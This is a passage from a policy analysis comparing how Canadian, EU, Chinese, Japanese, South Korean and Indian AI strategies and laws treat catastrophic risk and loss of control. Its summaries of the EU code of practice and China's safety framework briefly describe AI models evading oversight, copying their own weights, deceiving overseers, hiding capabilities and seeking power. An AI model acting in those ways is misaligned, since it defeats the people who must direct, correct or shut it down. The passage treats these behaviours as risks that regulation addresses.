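The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes the strategy as making "security and safety paramount". Of the four kinds of risk a plan might cover, harm to rights gets by far the most attention, followed by misuse, mainly fraud, disinformation and sexual deepfakes. Canada also commits to working with frontier companies and other governments to protect people and critical systems from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". Those threats could include AI-made weapons, but officials did not mention any.

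AI for All does not use the terms "catastrophic", "existential" or "loss of control". It mentions human extinction only indirectly, by reporting that half of Canadians regard AI "as a threat to humanity". It presents this figure as a sign of low trust, next to figures on how few people have had any training in AI, and does not consider whether the people who see a threat might be right. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three Canadian scientists it credits with founding modern AI, are among the best-known people who think the danger is real.

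Loss of control comes up under industrial policy, in a section on "Canadian champions". The section pairs Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, with LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025. LawZero is designing AI that could oversee the agents that frontier companies deploy, so that more capable systems remain "aligned with human interests". This is research on loss of control, though the section doesn't call it that. The government promised to support Canadian models "built with safety at their core" and classed such work as a strategic asset that could sell worldwide. Clifford had likewise counted Britain's testing institute among the country's strengths.

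The Canadian AI Safety Institute, founded in 2024, would get more money to track new risks and evaluate models openly. Unlike the British and American institutes, it still has "safety" in its name. But the government did not propose to give it a legal right to examine models, or to require anything of the companies that build them.

### The bill that died

Canada had once been ahead of most countries on AI legislation. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27. It would have required the people responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce risks of harm and bias. A minister could have ordered them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Critics objected that the government had consulted too little and left the most important definitions to later regulations.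 In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

The bill lapsed in committee when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025. That May, Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. Solomon soon said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits.

AI for All still says that trustworthy AI needs "a safety-first approach grounded in law", but the laws it promises concern consumer privacy and online safety. Legal 500 notes that the strategy gave no date for the online safety law, that an earlier version had also failed to survive a change of government, and that ministers had just introduced a new one, Bill C-34. Such laws can deal with a chatbot that harms a child or a company that misuses personal data, but they are poorly suited to a model that helps someone make a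 pathogen or copies itself out of a laboratory. The strategy includes no replacement for the minister's power to halt a dangerous system, the part of the old bill most relevant to a catastrophe.

### The EU: from trustworthy AI to the "AI continent"

The EU did much to popularize the phrase "trustworthy AI". In 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements: human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which turned several of these into legal duties. It would ban a few uses of AI, regulate "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applicants, and leave most others alone. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

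Four years later, the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) stated that the "global race for leadership in AI is far from over". It proposed to build computing infrastructure, open up data, spread AI through industry, train specialists and make the AI Act easier to follow. The main projects were AI factories, which combine supercomputers with data and support for start-ups and researchers, and up to five gigafactories for training frontier models, each with more than 100,000 advanced processors, at least four times as many as the best-equipped AI factory. Open Future's *AI Continent Action Plan* describes the Commission's plan as a strategic shift towards industrial competitiveness "alongside regulation". That description is accurate, because the Commission still called trustworthy, human-centric AI crucial for fundamental rights and the quality that the AI Act guarantees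 "a selling point for European providers".

The change of mood is clearest in how the plans treat artificial general intelligence. The British strategy of 2021 described it as a long-term danger, but the AI Continent Action Plan treats it as an ambition. The Commission expected the next frontier models to move towards general intelligence "matching human capabilities" and wanted European companies to have the money to build them. The plan did not discuss how people would keep such a system under control.

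In October the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) turned to the use of AI. Companies and public bodies were to adopt an "AI first policy". According to the Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* web page, this means considering AI as a possible solution in every strategic decision, while carefully weighing the benefits and risks. The page also promotes a "buy European" approach, especially in the public sector. Announcing the strategy, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "putting AI first also means putting safety first", according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU launches €1 billion Apply AI Strategy to accelerate adoption*.

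Safety is a smaller part of the strategy than her remark suggests. The section on "trust in the European market" aims to help companies comply with the AI Act through a help desk, an online compliance checker and guidelines. Trust here partly means that businesses are confident they understand the rules. Elsewhere the Commission called frontier AI "a strategic asset" and launched an initiative to develop it in Europe, with safety and security as "integral features" of the models.

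The Commission made a similar promise in the section on defence, security and space, where it said safety would be "embedded by design". It also referred to an expectation that frontier models could bring "strategic and military superiority". The promise matters more in this field than in others because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

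The EU put sovereignty in the title of its June 2026 plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) lists two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud computing and AI, along with an open-source strategy and a roadmap for AI in energy. In *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, the British defence think tank RUSI called dependence on foreign technology "a strategic liability" for Europe and asked whether the Commission could keep its resolve. The question had some basis, because the package had been postponed several times, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

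The latest plan, a blueprint for industrial AI, came from outside the Commission's staff. Jim Hagemann Snabe, a former head of the software company SAP, gave it to von der Leyen on 30 November. He was an unpaid special adviser, and according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he had suspended his membership of Google Cloud's advisory board while in the role. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports that he had planned to finish in March but released a first version early because AI was advancing so fast. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports his view that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China.

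Snabe's first principle is that AI must "preserve human agency", which echoes the first requirement in the 2019 guidelines. There, human agency covered both people's freedom to make informed choices and their ability to oversee a machine, so the principle refers only loosely to loss of control. EUbusiness describes his ten initiatives as being about computing power, chips, preventive healthcare, farming and "responsible defence systems". He counted Europe's "focus on safety" among its competitive strengths. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) points out that the blueprint is not binding. The Commission said it would review the recommendations.

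### Systemic risk in the AI Act

On their own, these plans give the impression that the EU had forgotten about catastrophic risk. In the AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission described the AI Act as "imposing requirements only on high-risk AI applications". This description omits the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the plan mentions elsewhere only in connection with the chapter's timetable and a code of practice.

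EU legislators added that chapter after ChatGPT's release and settled its main terms in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The summit's influence is visible in the Act's introductory recitals, which list loss of control among the dangers and describe it in the words of the Bletchley Declaration. The list also includes weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

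The Act calls these dangers *systemic risk*, meaning a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could significantly affect the EU through their reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Developers must evaluate designated and presumed systemic-risk models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

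These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaking them. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. British MPs found this kind of power missing in November 2026, and three American bills would create it.

The Commission deals with factories and adoption in its plans and with catastrophic risk in the law. Clifford's defenders could have made a similar argument about Britain, but Britain never passed such a law. A weakness of the Commission's approach is that the people planning gigafactories and frontier models have no safety goals of their own, and may come to see safety as a compliance matter for somebody else.

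### What the code of practice requires on loss of control

The Act states its duties in general terms, and the details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Bengio, the founder of LawZero, was one of the chairs. Signing is voluntary, and companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that refuse must show it another way. Most leading Western developers signed, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

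That chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory with a sufficiently capable model must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. It defines the last as people losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model reliably. For loss of control, a company has to do roughly the following:

1. It defines measurable levels of risk in advance and explains which of them it would accept.
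2. It looks for abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as evading oversight, copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals.
3. It tests the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and takes account of the possibility that the model hides what it can do.
4. It adds safeguards and goes ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it must take further measures, which may include holding the model back or withdrawing it.
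5. It sends the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on its findings by the time of release. It also reports serious incidents, within five days if a model has copied its own weights out of the company's systems.

The European code covers loss of control in more detail than any other government document discussed so far. It lists the behaviours to look for, whereas Trump's accord with six companies mentions "alignment" without defining it. The fourth step also allows a danger to delay a model, which the American documents of 2026 hardly do.

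Its main weakness is that each company sets its own level of acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge that level, but it needs staff who understand the tests as well as the developers do. The Act's duties also depend on a company offering its model in the EU, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratories is much harder for the AI Office to regulate, even though some of the most worrying failures could happen there.

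### The Digital Omnibus

The EU did postpone the part of the AI Act that concerns older, more familiar harms. In April 2025 the Commission wrote that it should "first gain experience" with the rules before considering new legislation on AI, though it also began asking businesses what could be simplified. That summer more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to several digital laws.

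The AI amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. It delayed the duties for uses such as hiring, credit and policing from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules from August 2027 to August 2028.

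The Commission called this simplification. Its best argument was that the technical standards telling companies how to meet their duties were late. Without them, a small firm would have to guess what the law required or pay consultants to do so. Not all of the amendment looks like deregulation, since it also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had called the omnibus proposals a historic rollback of digital rights, though they were also objecting to changes in data protection law. Their case against the AI delay is stronger than it may first appear, because the delay permanently exempts more systems. Under the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is mostly exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a later start also rewards companies that sell early. The late standards justified some delay, but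 a government that only wanted to wait for them could have kept the original cut-off for exempting old systems.

The omnibus changed little for catastrophic risk, because it did not postpone the duties on systemic risk. In December 2026, a frontier developer in the EU has legal duties to guard against losing control of its model, while an employer who uses AI to reject job applicants has another year before most of the Act's high-risk duties apply. This reverses the pattern in the early strategies, whose firmest actions concerned discrimination and privacy. Data protection and equality law still bind the employer, so the difference in protection is smaller than it would be under the Act alone.

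### What sovereignty means in each text

The Canadian and European plans use "sovereignty" for several different things, and the choice affects which suppliers they would replace.

| Text | Main test of sovereignty | Place left for American suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Location: secure "EU-based" cloud for the most critical uses | Considerable; the worry is "excessive dependence" |
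| Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Origin: models and services made in Europe | A preference for European products, without a ban on others |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, proposed June 2026 | A scale from location to ownership to control of the supply chain | Smaller at each level |
| AI for All, June 2026 | Legal control: infrastructure under Canadian operation and law | Hyperscalers welcome where Canadians benefit |
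| Industrial AI blueprint, November 2026 | Capacity: strength in models, governance, computing and chips | Unclear; a target of 15% of world computing does not settle who owns it |

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act defines sovereignty most exactly, because public bodies would use its definitions when they buy services. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels. The first requires infrastructure in the EU, and the second requires the provider to demonstrate independence from non-EU countries. The third adds tests of European ownership, control and staff, and the fourth requires a transparent supply chain free of foreign interference. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states,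 decide on it together.

The first level offers the least protection. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is in the EU, but American law can require the company to hand over data it holds abroad. Most advanced AI may be unable to meet the fourth level, because the chips come largely from American designers and Taiwanese factories.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The Apply AI Strategy* asks for something close to the third level. This association of smaller technology firms wants public money to go only to AI that is European-owned, European-governed and run on European infrastructure. The association's members would benefit from that rule, but ownership does matter when a foreign government can give orders to a supplier.

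Canadian officials rejected platforms that could be "restricted or withdrawn" by a foreign government. They did not name the United States, though its licensing rules caused the Anthropic shutdown in the same month. Canada would need its own models to withstand another shutdown, which is one reason officials want to keep Cohere in the country.

The EU also has a form of legal control that none of these tests measures. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information about an American model, evaluate it and press the developer to withdraw it from Europe, without owning any part of it. Canada's plan would put data centres under Canadian law but give the government no comparable power over the models inside them. The EU's power would be hard to use if hospitals and ministries relied on the model, and European alternatives would make it easier to use. This is a safety argument for sovereignty,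 but the Commission did not make it in the AI Continent Action Plan.

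## China, Japan, South Korea and India

The governments of China, Japan, South Korea and India have also built their AI plans around growth and national capability, so the shift toward these goals is not only Anglo-American. But they addressed risk differently from the White House and from one another. Chinese officials left catastrophic risk out of their development plans but described it more fully each year in a separate safety framework. South Korea passed a law that imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models. Japan passed a law with almost no duties, and India listed loss of control among the risks in its voluntary guidelines.

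### China's plans for adoption at home and abroad

In August 2025 China's State Council (2025) told every province and ministry to carry out its AI Plus initiative. The order, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are for smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The council did not define the rate, which could count people, companies or machines, so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the targets.

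Safety is the last of the order's eight supporting measures, which also include computing power, open-source software and training. The council asked officials to guard against opaque models, "hallucinations, and algorithmic bias", and to set up systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. It wanted AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy", using "trustworthy" in the older sense that the White House had replaced with political neutrality. The order calls for AI that is "safe, reliable, and controllable", but does not mention AI-made weapons, how people might lose control of AI, or what officials should do if they did.

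A month earlier, three days after Trump's Action Plan, the Chinese hosts of the World AI Conference in Shanghai had published a plan for other governments. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity" and asks countries to share data, open-source tools and infrastructure, especially with poorer countries. The tenth of its 13 points, on safety, recommends risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats, and ways of tracing AI services to "prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies", but does not specify what kind of misuse.

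Nearly every sentence of advice in that plan begins with "we need to" or "we support", and the plan sets no owner or date for any task. Despite its title, it is closer to a statement of principles than to an action plan. China was also offering itself as a partner to countries that wanted more AI, and a long passage on catastrophic risks might not have helped that effort.

A year later, Xi Jinping attended the conference in person for the first time (Vaid, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, 2026). On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and other departments issued a new plan for international cooperation. The plan covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). DigiChina's *Forum* describes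 the conference as a venue for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of global AI development while the two powers were taking "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models".

### AI in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature passed in March 2026, has more authority than either of these documents because it guides budgets and officials' priorities across government until 2030. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's translation, promises to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". It calls for domestic chips and software, more computing power, and AI in factories, clinics, schools and government offices.

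Readers disagreed about how ambitious China's planners were. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) points to a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support China's bid for leadership in AI and other technologies. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, found the government's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers had made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models by one index. Both readings can be right, because the planners were ambitious about industry and self-reliance but said rather little about building the world's most capable model.

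In *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, examined all 30 mentions of AI in China's plan. It identified the main change from the previous plan as a shift from treating AI as a research field to treating it as a tool for production. The planners also called for "exploring pathways towards general AI". Concordia AI believes this is the first use of the term in a major national policy document since 2023, but adds that the Chinese phrase is ambiguous and the wording cautious. Like the European Commission in its AI Continent plan, the Chinese planners mentioned general AI as a goal but did not discuss how to control it.

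The Five-Year Plan contains more about safety than its predecessor. It calls for algorithm registration, security assessments and a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system" with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the only abuses it names in its AI chapters are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Concordia AI considers general mechanisms sensible in a five-year document because particular risks may change. That is a fair reason to leave out a detailed list, but it does not explain why the planners named three familiar harms and no catastrophic one.

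Some officials and delegates spoke more directly at the political meetings where the legislature adopted the plan. The industry minister said AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, chairman of a cybersecurity company and a delegate to the government's main advisory body, warned that AI with superhuman abilities and broad permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. The premier's annual report also called for better AI governance, which Concordia AI says no earlier one had done.

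### Three editions of a safety framework

Chinese officials wrote most fully about catastrophic risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, writes the framework and has published a new edition every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees the work.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that officials also use it for keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. A Chinese promise of AI *anquan* may therefore have little to do with the concerns raised at Bletchley, so it matters which risks the promise covers.

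The first edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), already included some catastrophic risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that TC260 had considered AI that helps people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme case, AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. The second edition gave catastrophic risk more space and a higher rank.

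#### The 2025 edition

TC260 published Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, less than three weeks after AI Plus. Framework 2.0 describes progress as "beyond expectation" and cites models that reason through problems in steps and small, capable models that anyone can download.

According to passages quoted in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), extremists could use AI to learn how to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The risk arises because models are trained on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons, and some systems can also search outside documents while composing an answer. TC260's countermeasure was to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This could reduce what a model knows, but it would do less about a system that can look things up.

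In a more speculative passage on loss of control, TC260 said AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, "thereby creating risks of vying with humanity for control". It added a fifth governing principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for emergencies. The first requirement in its appendix on trustworthy AI is that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". TC260 thus put human control first, whereas most Western strategies had listed human oversight as one of several requirements for trustworthy AI.

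Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new edition brought AI's "existential risks" into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer quote this remark and treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect evidence of how influential Chinese scholars read the document.

Framework 2.0 also conflicts with AI Plus in places:

- The State Council wanted a thriving open-source sector and suggested that universities give students credit for contributing to it. TC260 warned that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", although its remedy was only to assess their flaws better.
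- The State Council praised AI's role in "providing emotional comfort and companionship". TC260 warned that users could become emotionally dependent on human-like products.
- The State Council promoted AI across the economy and expected it to create jobs as well as threaten some. TC260 wrote that demand for traditional labour was in marked decline.

The two documents differ in emphasis because AI Plus is an order to spread AI, while the framework lists the technology's risks. The differences also reflect a division of work, since the NDRC coordinates AI Plus and the internet regulator oversees the framework. The EU has a similar division between its AI plans and the AI Act.

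#### The 2026 edition

The Chinese preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, says that AI is already showing signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn to optimise themselves and improve recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control. The preface describes the beginning of a process that might lead to runaway AI, which the framework had treated a year earlier as something that could not be ruled out in the future.

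They also warned that AI had made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that dangers in computer networks were spreading to the physical world. The longest of the three appendices is a new framework for managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained why in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that until recently people's real-world behaviour had been projected into virtual space, but agents now act in virtual space and affect the real world.

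The order of priorities did not change. In its opening principles, TC260 called innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务), and preventing risk the starting point and purpose of governance. The official announcement, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the same core method as before, which is to classify the risks and then respond with technology and broader governance.

### How much the Chinese framework counts for

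None of the three editions is binding, so they may be mainly for show. TC260 published English translations and said the first edition was meant to implement a diplomatic initiative of the Chinese government. Such a document is clearly useful to a country that wants to lead on global AI governance.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was mostly for Chinese officials and companies. TC260 released the second edition at a national cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week, where China launched a different initiative. More importantly, within four months of the first edition TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Ten days after the second edition came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.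 SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious", which depend on how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it.

The third edition came out at the same domestic event, and Wen thought regulators could use it to assess the companies they supervise. This supports Sheehan and Singer's reading, but so far mainly labelling requirements have become binding. Sheehan and Singer also note that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, and that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

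Other official texts from the same period are similarly limited. In October 2025, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law that mentions risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and promote. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a government white paper on arms control as apparently the first central government policy document to highlight the use of AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses. However, the white paper's sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention dangers from AI.

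China's leadership may not have decided what to make of the idea of losing control of AI. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda even before Anthropic's Mythos model, but that officials "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The documents fit this account well. Loss of control became more prominent in them three years in a row, which is unlikely if officials had rejected the idea. But it was left out of the Five-Year Plan, where it would probably have appeared if they had fully accepted it.

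AI safety was still gaining attention in China in the autumn of 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* report that China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to AI in biology in September, and that experts had drafted possible AI laws by mid-October. China and the United States had also begun a dialogue on AI in May. That same month, Concordia AI reported from its own tests of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

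### Japan's promotion law and Basic Plan

Japan's parliament passed its first AI law in May 2025, and the law took full effect that September. Its official name refers to promoting research, development and use, and the government said it aimed to make Japan the "most AI-friendly country in the world". Officials worried that the country had fallen behind. In a government survey, about a quarter of Japanese people had used generative AI, compared with more than two-thirds of Americans and about four-fifths of Chinese people.

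The law's basic principles include a warning that improper development or use of AI could lead to crime, "leakage of personal information" and copyright infringement. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, and then give guidance or advice. The law sets no fines and no tests that a model must pass, and it gives officials no power to withdraw a model from the market. For anything stronger, the government relies on existing laws and on companies' fear of bad publicity.

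The law also created a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, to draw up a national plan. The cabinet adopted this Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. Its subtitle refers to Japan's revival through "trustworthy AI", a phrase that had nearly disappeared from American policy. Ministers wanted people to use AI more, Japanese companies to build more of it, and the country to help shape international rules. They expected trust to encourage use and give Japanese products an advantage. The European Commission had likewise called the quality guaranteed by the AI Act "a selling point", although European companies have to meet legal requirements to claim it.

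The Basic Plan covered a wider range of risks than the law, including false answers, discrimination, excessive dependence on AI, job losses, energy use and cyberattacks. Loss of control was not one of the main categories.

Japan dealt most clearly with catastrophic risk in an earlier international text, the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct. Japan led the process as chair of the G7 in 2023 and has continued to promote it abroad. Under the voluntary code, developers of advanced AI should look for risks from CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves or train other models. Japan's own law does not make any of these checks mandatory.

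### South Korea's top-three ambition and AI Basic Act

South Korea has the most explicit ranking goal of the four countries. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the country to become one of the "top three AI powers", which in practice means third behind the United States and China. His government created a strategy committee to coordinate the effort, and the committee's action plan has roughly a hundred tasks, mostly on computing, data, talent, industry and public services.

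Korean officials treat sovereignty largely as a matter of who trained the model. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage, to build Korean models with public support, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known AI developers, because its model used a component with weights trained by Alibaba and so did not meet the ministry's standard of independence. Anyone can download those weights and run them in Korea, and Alibaba cannot switch off a copy. The ministry therefore wanted proof that Koreans could build the whole model themselves, not just protection against a supplier withdrawing its product.

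The main Korean text on risk is the AI Basic Act. Parliament passed it in December 2024, before Lee's election, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026. The full title refers to both the development of AI and the "establishment of trust". Much of the Act is about support for industry, but it also has three sets of obligations:

1. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and must label its output.
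2. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results where they can and have people supervise the system.
3. Developers of very powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to "AI-related safety incidents", and report the results to the science ministry.

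The third set of duties, the one relevant to catastrophic risk, applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations that also meet further conditions on how advanced and how risky they are. This computing threshold is the same as in Biden's order and ten times the EU's. A system could pass it and still have none of these duties if it doesn't meet the other conditions.

The Act doesn't specify which catastrophes developers should look for. A company that took the third duty seriously would test whether its models could help with weapons or showed signs of escaping human control. But a company could check only for inaccurate answers and still argue that it had assessed its risks. The EU's code of practice leaves less room for this because it lists the dangers to assess.

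Enforcement is also mild. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year. Start-ups still complained that the rules were vague and costly, while civil society groups said the Act did too little for people harmed by AI decisions. The fine is too small to matter to a large frontier developer, so the law's effect will depend on how closely the ministry reads the reports. Even so, South Korea gave frontier safety a legal basis, which British ministers had promised to do and put off, while still pursuing a place among the top three AI powers.

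### India's mission, guidelines and summit

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of more than ₹10,300 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Its slogan is "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". The government uses the money to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to chips, collect datasets, train people and support Indian models, especially ones that work in India's many languages. "Safe and trusted AI" is one of the mission's seven pillars.

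In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which begin with seven principles. The first is trust and the third is "innovation over restraint". The ministry explained that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Its list of risks nevertheless includes malicious use, discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, threats to national security and "loss of control", a risk not named in Clifford's Plan or the White House's.

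The ministry proposed modest action on the listed risks. It saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage and preferred existing laws, voluntary commitments, a database of AI incidents and advice from India's AI Safety Institute. Officials wanted to learn which harms occur in India before regulating them. This is sensible for frequent harms such as fraud, because officials can learn from each case, but it is a poor way to prepare for loss of control, where learning from the first serious case may be too late.

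India did regulate synthetic media more firmly. In February 2026 the government required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video. It also cut their deadline for removing certain unlawful material to three hours. The rules came into force on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley.

#### The New Delhi summit

The summit was the first of the series in a developing country, and the organisers concentrated on what AI could do for such countries. The declaration covers access to computing, skills, scientific research, economic growth, energy efficiency, and secure and trusted AI. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, both endorsed it, as did China. All of its commitments are voluntary, so they gave up little by endorsing it. The declaration has nothing as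 direct as the Bletchley Declaration's sentence about "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to set limits on severe risks from their models. In New Delhi, leading developers promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models better in languages other than English. These commitments are useful to a country like India, but they would not reveal whether a model was trying to deceive its overseers.

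Catastrophic risk came up at the summit in a session on international safety coordination. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* summarises the arguments of ministers from smaller countries. Singapore's Josephine Teo wanted governments to invest in rigorous testing and agree on compatible safety standards. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo said that rules have little practical effect without an agency to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries need help to build safety into AI systems before deploying them on a large scale. These speakers saw access and safety as partly the same problem, since a government without experts or computers cannot check what it is buying.

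Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, was more alarmed. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports that at the session he described a "cutthroat race" among the top companies to build superintelligence and called for a slowdown until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The panel agreed that the next 12 to 24 months were critical for setting up effective governance. The declaration did not call for a slowdown or set such a deadline.

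### The four countries compared

China, South Korea and India differ greatly in how they describe extreme risks, but all three require companies to label AI-generated content. Labelling costs companies little, officials can check compliance, and deepfakes have already harmed people. A duty to prevent loss of control over AI is much harder to write and enforce. South Korea comes closest to having one, but its law lets developers decide which risks to look for.

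| Country | Stated goal | Risks named | Action attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | "Seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications" | Five-Year Plan: "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". Safety framework: weapons, cyberattack, AI "vying with humanity for control" | Binding rules on labelling; the framework is guidance that can lead to technical standards |
| Japan | "Most AI-friendly country in the world" | Crime, "leakage of personal information", copyright infringement; also cyberattack and job losses in the Basic Plan | Investigation, guidance and advice; no fines |
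| South Korea | One of the "top three AI powers" | "AI-related safety incidents"; harm to life, safety and basic rights | Risk management and reports for the most powerful systems; labelling; small fines, postponed for at least a year |
| India | "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India" | "Loss of control", malicious use, discrimination, threats to national security | Voluntary measures and an incident database; binding rules on labelling |

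## Why the wording changed: text studies, consultation responses and drafters' accounts

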